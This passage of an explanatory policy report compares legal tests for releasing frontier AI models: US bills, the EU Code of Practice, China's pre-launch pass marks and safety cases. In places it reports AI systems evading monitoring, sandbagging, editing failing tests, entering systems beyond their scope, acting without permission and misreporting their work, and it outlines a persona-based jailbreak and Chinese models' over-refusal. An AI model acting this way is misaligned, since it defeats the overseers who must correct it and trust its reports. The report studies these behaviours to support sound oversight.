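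The benefits are uncertain too, because the bill does not specify whether a model's "anticipated benefits" include everything people will do with it or only what they couldn't have done with an older model. If the previous model already provides $45 billion of the $50 billion, the new one adds $5 billion, and both break-even probabilities fall to a tenth. A developer would have a strong incentive to use the larger figure and to commission economic studies that support it, though such studies would be of little use to it under the other tests.

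The standard also allows a more valuable model to carry more risk. A model worth $1 trillion could pass with almost a 1% chance of causing a $100 trillion loss, although the people who would suffer the loss might not be the ones who benefit.

The test can also let a company skip a cheap precaution. Suppose a model has $50 billion in benefits and a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion loss. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. A $100 million monitoring system would halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $10 billion. SB 1047's reasonable-care standard would probably have required the company to install it, but the FRONTIER Act would not, because the benefits already exceed the expected loss. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that costs much less than the expected loss it prevents.

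A licensed outside assessor would judge whether a very large developer meets the test and recommend corrections. No official would apply the test before release. The developer would have to cooperate with the assessor, respond in writing and publish a redacted report. The bill would penalize very large developers for violating these requirements, but not for failing the test. A developer with a bad report could keep its model on the market unless the Secretary of Commerce ordered a suspension because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer challenged a provisional order at a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

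### Criteria set in advance

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for providers of the most capable models. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must decide what level of risk they will accept before they know whether a model meets it.

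For each systemic risk, the company defines measurable tiers. It bases them mainly on what a model can do, and may also consider what it tends to do. The company explains why a model at a given tier would be acceptable, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

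For example, a company might call the risk of sabotage acceptable if a model evades monitoring in fewer than 10% of trials designed to tempt it. With a safety margin, it would treat a result of 6% as a failure, because testers may have missed the prompts most likely to trigger the behavior. If the limit were not set before testing, a company that wanted to launch could decide that 6% was acceptable after seeing the result.

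The company explains its decision in a model report, which it normally gives to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The report describes the model and its intended behavior, sets out why the company considers the risks acceptable, and identifies conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This comes closer than any American law in force to making the developer argue that its model is safe enough. Safety cases develop this form of argument further. But the AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, and the European Commission must establish a breach before it can fine a provider.

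The Code also deals with alignment more directly than the American laws do. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible sources includes deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and misalignment with human intent or values. A signatory must therefore assess these, but it doesn't have to prove the model is aligned. It could instead argue that the model lacks the ability to escape, or that its safeguards would stop an attempt.

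The company still chooses the tiers and can revise them, but it must give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. Anthropic's difficulty with its own thresholds also applies here. Under a safety margin, a company treats an ambiguous result as crossing the threshold, which works if the next safeguards are available. If they don't exist yet, the company has to hold back the model or loosen the criteria. Because the code is voluntary, it can also withdraw its signature and try to show compliance another way.

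### A number set by the regulator

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that a regulator, rather than companies, name the categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each. A developer would have to show that its activities stay below every limit. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 each for widespread loss of control, biological weapons and cyberattacks that threaten national security, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. It does not recommend these specific figures.

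The paper's models include nuclear safety and aviation. It reports that a reactor design must be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. It also cites a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission goal that limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of the other risks of death people face. For large airliners, American and European regulators expect designers to show that a catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at around one in a billion per flight hour.

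Unlike these numbers, the example figures for AI have no units. The reactor figure applies to each reactor, so 100 reactors at the limit would average one damaged core a century. If a regulator applied the 1 in 100,000 limit to each new AI model, and developers released 40 models a year, the combined risk could reach 1 in 2,500 a year. A limit for each company or for the whole industry would give a different total, and an industry limit would also require someone to divide the permitted risk among competitors.

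A fixed limit ignores benefits. For the $50 billion model with a possible $100 trillion loss, the FRONTIER Act's break-even point was 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times looser than a limit of 1 in 100,000. A developer would also find it harder to talk a regulator out of a published number than to adjust an estimate of benefits. But a developer can comply only if it can estimate its risk that precisely.

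Engineers in the older industries can often estimate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands, and nothing can disable both at once, they fail together once in a million. A developer can't multiply the failure rates of two alignment tests this way, because a model that recognizes one test may recognize the other. The model's weights also don't divide into components with known failure rates.

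*Affirmative safety* proposes that regulators examine a model's internals and training as well as its behavior. In one proposed exercise, developers would use tools that examine models' internals to distinguish between models that behave identically on the chosen inputs. Some of these models follow instructions sincerely, while others have learned to follow them only when observed. The paper suggests using as many as 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and repeating the exercise in several settings. According to the paper, interpretability research at the time of publication had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an affirmative case for safety.

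After a near miss such as the break-in at Hugging Face, the proposal would also require the developer to explain why its agents behaved as they did before a regulator could count the limited damage in its favor. It supports this by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Earlier flights had shown unexpected damage without a catastrophe, and he argued that this did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the cause.

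### Testing by the government

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models above the 10^26 threshold. Developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, including source code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy a model until they had complied.

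The bill lists scheming behavior among the dangers the program would examine. The term covers an AI system that deceives people, for instance by hiding its true capabilities or objectives, or that works to undermine human oversight. The bill treats loss of control as a separate danger, which includes a system pursuing goals its operators did not intend. Of the American texts compared here, this bill comes closest to requiring an alignment test before release.

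A developer would have to take part in the testing but would not have to achieve any particular result. The department would collect data on the likelihood of different incidents and use it to recommend permanent rules to Congress. The deployment ban would not apply to a developer that had cooperated just because a tester found that its model schemed. China's pre-launch tests do have pass marks, though they measure different things.

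This arrangement avoids an argument over who must prove safety, because the developer supplies the model and the government tests it. But the quality of the evidence then depends on an agency that has to hire people able to test the newest models, and a slow agency could delay a safe model as easily as a dangerous one. Developers would probably run the same kinds of tests in advance to avoid learning about a problem from the government. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

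### How one model fares under all six

Dogwood, the invented model from earlier, shows that the tests can give very different results for the same facts. Its company has kept every promise in its framework. It declined the $100 million monitoring system. It had decided in advance to accept the risk of losing control only if the model never disabled its monitoring in tests, but in one test the model disabled it. For now, we assume that the estimated 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe is correct.

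| Test | Who has to prove what | Result for Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| Own framework (SB 53, Illinois) | The state: that the company broke its framework | Release is lawful |
| No unreasonable risk (SB 1047, first RAISE Act) | The state: that the risk was unreasonable | Probably unlawful, because the company refused a cheap safeguard |
| Benefits outweigh risk (FRONTIER Act) | An outside assessor judges; the government must justify an emergency stop | Meets the standard |
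| Criteria set in advance (EU Code) | The company justifies its decision; the Commission must establish a breach to impose a fine | Fails the company's own criterion |
| Regulator's number (affirmative safety) | The company: that the risk is below the limit | Fails, at 20 times a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
| Government testing (Hawley-Blumenthal) | The company: that it took part | Release is lawful once it has cooperated |

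If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, Dogwood would also fail the FRONTIER Act's test, since the expected loss would rise to $100 billion. The results under SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would be the same however dangerous the model was. Those rules are the easiest to enforce because nobody has to estimate the risk, but for the same reason they cannot by themselves keep a dangerous model off the market.

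### The dispute over the burden of proof

Supporters of putting the burden on developers argue that whoever creates a risk should show that it is acceptable. *Affirmative safety* points out that high-risk industries with mature safety systems already work this way. The developer also has most of the evidence. It knows how it trained the model, can run tests that outsiders can't, and employs many of the people who understand the results.

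Requiring a developer to prove safety also gives it an incentive to pay for better tests, because missing evidence delays its own product. If the government has to prove danger instead, a developer that runs few tests leaves little evidence against itself.

Critics reply that a burden of proof makes sense only if there is an agreed way to meet it. A drug company knows what kind of clinical trial a regulator will accept before it starts one, but there is no accepted test for showing that a model will behave well when unobserved. Anthropic can examine its own models more closely than almost anyone else, and it reports that evaluation science is too undeveloped to determine whether those models have crossed its thresholds. If a developer can't show that a risk is low and the government can't show that it is high, the side with the burden loses. A rule that always places the burden on the developer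 therefore amounts to a ban on the strongest models.

This objection is right about a demand for near certainty, but a legislature can put the burden of proof on developers and set a lower standard. It could require them to show that a risk is more likely than not to be acceptable, or to make a strong argument for the particular use they plan. A company that wants to run a model on a sealed network would have less to show than one that wants to give it control of a power grid. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry follow this approach. For sabotage, a developer can begin with a fairly simple case that the model isn't capable enough to do serious damage, and evidence about the model's tendencies should carry more weight as that case becomes harder to make. The difficulty will return once models are too capable for the simple case, as they already are for the one based on Anthropic's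 quick biology tests.

A legal requirement can also encourage people to develop the missing method. The United States began requiring evidence of safety for new drugs in 1938, a decade before the best-known early randomized trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis. It began requiring evidence that drugs work in 1962, and in 1970 the Food and Drug Administration defined an adequate and well-controlled study. The comparison is limited because researchers can give a drug to a thousand people and count the outcomes, whereas an AI system might behave differently when it recognizes a test. This history supports requiring better evidence from AI developers, but it doesn't guarantee that a reliable alignment test will follow.

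Critics also warn that a strict burden would let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic made this argument for dropping its own unconditional promise, and it is strongest against promises that one company makes alone. A law would hold back every developer in the country equally, which would remove much of the domestic problem. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. The objection still has some force because the law would not cover foreign competitors unless their governments adopted something similar.

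The developer and the government could also split the burden. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to produce evidence on specified questions, such as how it tested for deception and what happened in every serious incident. The government would then have to show that the evidence revealed an unacceptable risk. A developer could no longer benefit from failing to look for problems, and an unanswerable question would not block a release forever. But some dangerous models would be released because their risk was too uncertain for the government to prove.

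American drug law once used a similar compromise. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug if the government did not object to its application within a set period. Congress did not require approval first until 1962. For AI, a waiting period would give officials time to read the evidence without letting a slow agency hold up a model indefinitely. It suits a model that the company runs on its own servers and can withdraw if officials find a problem after the deadline, but it is a poor fit for one whose weights the company plans to publish, because published copies cannot be recalled.

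## China's tests before release and their pass marks

China already makes a model's public release conditional on its outputs. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in mainland China has to assess its safety and file the service with the state, and a national standard sets the scores the model should reach. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, reports in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026.

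### Which services have to file

The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven national authorities issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The Measures apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they don't apply to internal research and use.

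Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing before release if a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the translation used by Pan and Xu (2026) in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Companies and officials read this broadly, to cover more than social networks. The registered applications include a dictionary, a hospital assistant and a household appliance maker's model, according to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*.

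According to Sabio's guide for foreign companies, *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company needs a full filing for a model that it developed, fine-tuned or runs itself. An application that calls someone else's filed model needs only a simpler registration with the local office, normally without a review of the model's training.

### From question bank to filing number

The details of the assessment are in standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024, TC260-003. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research center at Georgetown University, gives the full text. For a company filing its own model, the process runs roughly as follows:

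1. The company compiles at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and writes three banks of test questions.
2. It samples its training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.
3. It tests the model's answers and refusals, and checks other safeguards such as complaint channels, monitoring staff and protections for children.
4. It files through the CAC's local office, and the national office completes the filing.
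5. It launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number prominently.
6. It assesses the model again after every important update.

The last step covers retraining, which the FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification handles badly. A Chinese company must retest a retrained model if the update counts as "important", which the standard doesn't define.

The CAC also checks models itself. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report according to which specialized CAC teams audited models, mainly to check how they responded to politically sensitive questions. The agency can fine companies or shut them down. The CAC says that during a campaign from April to July 2025, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its filtering.

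The number of filings has grown quickly. According to Pan and Xu, 238 services completed the process in 2024. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) puts the running total at 1,112 by the end of August 2026 and 1,245 two months later. A further 955 applications had registered by then. These figures count services, not models or companies, and include only completed filings, so they don't show how many services failed or gave up.

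### The marks

The main question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Each of the 17 risks involving political content, violence or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. A second bank must contain at least 500 questions the model should refuse to answer, and a third at least 500 it should answer. The company must update all three banks at least once a month.

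| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 100 |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |
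| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |

A model has to pass all the output tests, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. This matters most for the limit on refusing harmless questions, because it is the only test that a chatbot would fail if it refused every question. Such a chatbot would do very well on the acceptable-answer test, since a refusal rarely contains anything prohibited, and it would refuse everything it was supposed to refuse. The bank of questions that a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by teaching the model to avoid these subjects altogether.

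The 90% mark also applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't reach it by adding a keyword filter to a model that would otherwise fail. It has to change how the model itself behaves, which makes this an alignment prerequisite in a fairly strict but narrow sense.

The "GB/T" label means the national standard is only recommended, but it has practical force because the compulsory filing process uses it. The 90% mark is firmer than the others because it is in the main requirements, while the 95% and 5% marks appear only in an appendix of reference methods. CSET adds that it's unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models. Some of those companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, which probably kept the tests practical but also gave the companies a say in how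 hard they would be.

A model can pass these tests while failing badly on one risk. Suppose it gives an unacceptable answer to all 50 questions about promoting terrorism and answers the rest acceptably. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 of the 50, so the model would score about 97.5%. It would probably pass the refusal test too. If 20 of the 500 questions in that bank concern terrorism, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them, and the pass mark allows 15 failures. A regulator could fix this by setting a minimum score for each risk, but would need larger samples to measure each one reliably.

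The company also writes its own test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but doesn't require the company to keep the final test questions out of training. A model could therefore learn the answers to questions it has seen without learning to handle new ones. Monthly updates to the questions help only if the new ones differ enough from the old.

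### What counts as an acceptable answer

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. Many of these, such as defamation, invasion of privacy, and discrimination by sex or ethnicity, would be familiar to developers anywhere. But the list begins with violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity, and harming the country's image.

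In this system, an aligned model follows the state's content rules as well as ordinary safety rules. If alignment includes obeying legal limits, a Chinese chatbot that won't discuss a banned protest is aligned in that respect, even though it withholds true information from its user. A pass mark measures conformity to whatever the government puts on its list of requirements. Democracies could use the same method with a different list, but they would still have to decide who writes it and what it may contain.

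People disagree about individual answers even with a fixed list. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three legal experts label 249 sampled questions for *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. The experts' agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model close to the 90% mark could therefore pass or fail depending on who judges its answers.

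### What the rules seem to have changed

Chinese models behave differently from American ones on politics. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in up to 100 separate conversations per setting. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

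It's harder to show that the rules caused this. Chinese models also learn from text that the state has censored for decades, and companies may be giving their customers what they want. Two comparisons suggest that these explanations aren't enough. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, and switching from Chinese to English changed a model's refusal rate by much less than the difference between the two groups. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one whose tested version came out before the Measures took effect. But its academic origins may explain the difference, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation was the cause.

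Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that China's state-controlled information system also affects the training data of models built outside China, although it doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked more closely at what triggers a refusal. When they changed only the country a request concerned, Chinese models were much more likely to refuse if that country was China. The models were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organize than requests that merely expressed an opinion, even when the organizing was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

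But the models were less selective than the censors and also refused some criticism unrelated to organizing. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a company risks punishment for letting prohibited content through, so refusing too much is safer. The 5% limit on refusals should counteract this, but it covers only the company's own question bank. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek even refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

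*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek's R1 model censors political answers in several languages, and that this censorship carries over to models trained on its outputs. A rule for public services in China can therefore affect users in other countries, including people who run a copy of the model on their own computers.

Foreign models can still score well on most subjects. Cui and colleagues tested 20 models on 2,303 questions, using the 2024 version of the requirements. Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0%. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on constitutional questions and socialist values, and small on commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property. Some models reached high scores partly by refusing borderline questions, which the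 limit on refusals should catch.

Cui and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They told each model that it had a dangerous persona and then that it must not refuse. The average score fell from 97.0% to 90.6% for the Chinese models and from 88.6% to 61.4% for the foreign ones. This suggests that Chinese training holds up fairly well against jailbreaks on these subjects, but Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often weren't the hardest to circumvent. A developer therefore can't use a high refusal rate as evidence that its safeguards are strong. The standard's output tests have no separate pass mark for jailbreaks.

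### Why a good score says little about an agent

China has defined a standard for how models behave and enforced it for more than a thousand services without stopping the industry. This answers one common objection to alignment prerequisites, that a government could never do so. The task is easier than it looks because an examiner can identify a prohibited answer by reading it, without knowing anything about the model's goals.

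An agent's answers may not reveal its misconduct. A coding model that edits a failing test instead of fixing the bug would probably say, if asked, that this is wrong, so it would pass a question-and-answer exam and could still cheat at work. To catch it, examiners would have to give it a long task, ideally with no sign that anyone was checking, and inspect what it did. The Chinese standard includes no such test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares regulation in several jurisdictions, gives the Chinese system a 3 for its reach over outputs and a 0 for agents.

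The pass marks also suit harms where each incident does limited damage. A company whose service occasionally defames someone can correct the answer and compensate the victim. A 90% mark would be nearly useless for instructions to make a biological weapon, because a user who was refused nine times could ask a tenth. The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although a catch-all for illegal content may cover some dangerous instructions.

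Another gap is that the Measures exclude internal research, so they would not cover a hacking test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Any rule triggered only by release would have the same gap.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, lists loss of control over AI among the technology's risks. *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework and the Interim Measures as part of the foundation of Chinese AI policy. The framework is guidance and, unlike the Measures, doesn't bind companies. A comprehensive AI law could make some of that guidance compulsory. Such a law has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that China hasn't yet enacted it.

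## Safety cases as the developer's argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Chinese developers are tested against fixed pass marks, whereas a developer writing a safety case chooses its own evidence and must explain why it is enough. This suits agents, whose misconduct may not show in their answers to test questions, because the developer can use training records, long trial tasks and logs of real work. Choosing its own evidence also makes it easier for the developer to convince itself that an unsafe system is safe.

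### Reactors, oil platforms and railways

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore industry followed after explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988, killing 167 people. Under regulations from 1992, an operator could not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, had accepted its safety case.

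Britain introduced rail safety cases in 1994, as it was privatizing its railways. At first Railtrack, the company that owned the tracks, decided whether to accept the safety cases of the train companies, which were also its customers. After a collision at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people in 1999, new regulations gave that decision to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

Before safety cases, a company in these industries usually showed that its equipment was safe by following detailed design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s suggested a company could follow the rules without working out how its own plant might fail. They found little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, although most practitioners think they do. Major accidents are so rare that it is hard to compare companies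 that use safety cases with companies that don't.

### The parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues give an early account of how safety cases could work for frontier AI. They divide a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their example, the scope describes a model that anyone with a free account can use, along with its training and safeguards. The objective, or top claim, is that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million a year. The argument breaks this into sub-claims that the model doesn't cross certain thresholds of dangerous capability. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside testers, and consultations with experts on where to set the thresholds.

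The sketch also shows how hard it is to connect evidence to a probability. Expert opinion and a set of capability tests can support a judgment that a catastrophe is unlikely, but they can't distinguish one chance in ten million from one in ten thousand. Buhl and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and don't claim it would be sound.

A safety case also lists its assumptions, so that people can tell when it no longer holds. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case. This requirement covers retraining, which the FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification could miss.

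A defeater, as engineers use the term, is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. Some defeaters contradict a claim, such as a log of an agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. Others remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false, as when testers discover that their instructions revealed that the task was a test. A good safety case lists the defeaters the developer knows about and explains how it dealt with each one.

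Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so inconclusive evidence counts against the developer. A developer that follows its framework would still have to explain why doing so makes the model safe enough.

### Cannot, would not be able to, would not try

The simplest argument is that the model cannot do the harm. If it lacks the biology knowledge to help anyone make a weapon, its aims hardly matter. Buhl and colleagues thought this argument would work for the systems of 2024, but not for systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic found with its quick biology tests that the argument can stop working. Developers of coding agents often can't make it at all, because customers pay for an agent that can change files and run commands.

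An argument from inability also relies on the model performing as well as it can in the tests. A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms, would look less capable than it is.

A developer can instead argue that external safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. But a more capable model will be better at getting around these safeguards.

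The remaining argument, called the alignment claim, is that the model could do the harm but can be trusted not to try. The safety case depends more on this claim as capability grows. The chance of harm is at most the chance that the model is able to cause it multiplied by the chance that it would try if able. Suppose the acceptable limit is 1 in 10,000. If the developer can show that the model has only a 1% chance of being able, the developer must also show that the chance it would try is no more than 1%. Once the model is certainly able, the chance that it would try must be no more than 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times lower.

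*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out these three arguments and a fourth for much more powerful systems. In the fourth, people defer to AI advisers they have good reason to believe. This argument also depends on alignment, because the developer would first need to show that the advisers were trustworthy.

Even a sound alignment claim may not be enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that a fully aligned system could still slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

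### An outline case for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to sell Elder, an invented coding agent, to software firms. The company's top claim is that when Elder works on a customer's code with standard permissions, it goes outside its authorized scope in fewer than one task in 10,000. The scope is the files, accounts and services that the customer has allowed it to use. The claim doesn't cover other settings, such as a bank's payment system. Even if the claim is true, there could be almost 200 breaches a day if customers run two million tasks a day, so the company would also have to show how serious a breach could be.

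| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Elder can tell what its scope is | Tasks with clear, vague and conflicting permissions | False information about its surroundings |
| Training did not reward leaving the scope | Review of training tasks, scoring and high-scoring runs | An overlooked task in which trespassing earned points |
| Elder stays in scope in tests and staff use, even when this means failing | Impossible tasks, tasks with stray passwords, logs of staff use | Breaches that the log searches missed |
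| **Weakest link:** Elder behaves the same at customers' sites as in tests | Tests copied from real jobs, comparison of logs, study of the model's internals | Signs that Elder recognizes tests |

An agent that understands its instructions can still trespass if they are wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A safety case for those tests should have listed the lack of internet access as an assumption and named someone to check it.

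To assess training, a reviewer would look for tasks that an agent could complete faster by using a password it happened to find, and check whether runs that did so scored well. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo Research examining a similar claim at OpenAI, that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo is also assessing whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

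In an audit of about 2,000 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to exceed its limits about 85% less often than two recent Claude models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). This reduction is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the rate of such attempts is below one in 10,000. Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests, but its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

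OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have failed this part of the case. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company shelved the model in September partly because it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, so a developer could not have relied on the model's reports to count breaches.

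How useful logs are depends on how well the developer searches them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that also had internet access and included the fourth incident. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that the test results are sound and 60% confident that Elder behaves the same for customers as it does in tests. If these judgments are independent, reviewers can be only 57% confident in a conclusion that needs both. More of the same testing might raise the first figure to 99%, but their overall confidence would rise only to 59%. The company would do better to spend the money on tests that Elder can't distinguish from ordinary work. The evidence about training and understanding also gives some reason to expect good behavior on tasks nobody thought to test.

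### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" while leaving out much of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. AI researchers mostly try to justify releasing a finished model by pointing out that testers have not found a serious problem with it.

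They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't argue why the evidence supports the claim. They object to a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because regulators adopted safety cases partly to avoid rigid rules. And they ask when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard. A case that covers only catastrophes costing billions of dollars could leave out such a goal while it was still doing smaller damage.

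Under their approach, a developer would start a hazard log before training a model and keep it until retiring the model. An early entry for Elder might be "uses passwords it finds". The developer would first try to eliminate the hazard by removing training tasks that reward this behavior. If that didn't work, it would reduce the likelihood or severity of the harm, record how much risk remained, and name a risk owner, who would decide whether to accept that risk or pay for more work.

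British safety law requires the risk owner to base that decision on whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A company can stop adding precautions only when the next one would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Dogwood's company, which met the FRONTIER Act's standard without buying the monitoring system, would clearly fail this test.

The 2026 incidents support the criticism about timing, since they happened during testing and training. The comparison with aircraft works less well for alignment. An engineer usually knows what each part of an engine does, but a developer can remove a bad training task without knowing whether the tendency is gone. The hazard log would record that someone acted on the problem, but the developer would still have to find out whether the action worked. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the older industries' quantitative methods may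 not transfer. Buhl and colleagues had noted that some industries prepare a case before building a system and update it throughout its life, though they used release as their main example.

### Nimrod and the search for support

People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they are tempted to look only for evidence in its favor. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision.

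The standard example of a poor safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, probably after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the safety case for the fleet the year before. In his 2009 review for the government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful case would have found the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

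A similar assumption could enter an AI developer's safety case unnoticed. If ten earlier models caused no disaster, the developer may presume the eleventh is safe before starting the case, and then read ambiguous results as evidence of safety.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. For AI, Clymer and colleagues instead proposed that reviewers read the developer's safety case alongside a risk case arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution about the name, but it doesn't show that a written opposing argument would fail. For Elder, a second team could receive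 the same logs and a bonus for finding the strongest reason not to release.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' judgment, and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and only then puts it into an argument. This works if the people writing the case can report bad news without fear for their jobs.

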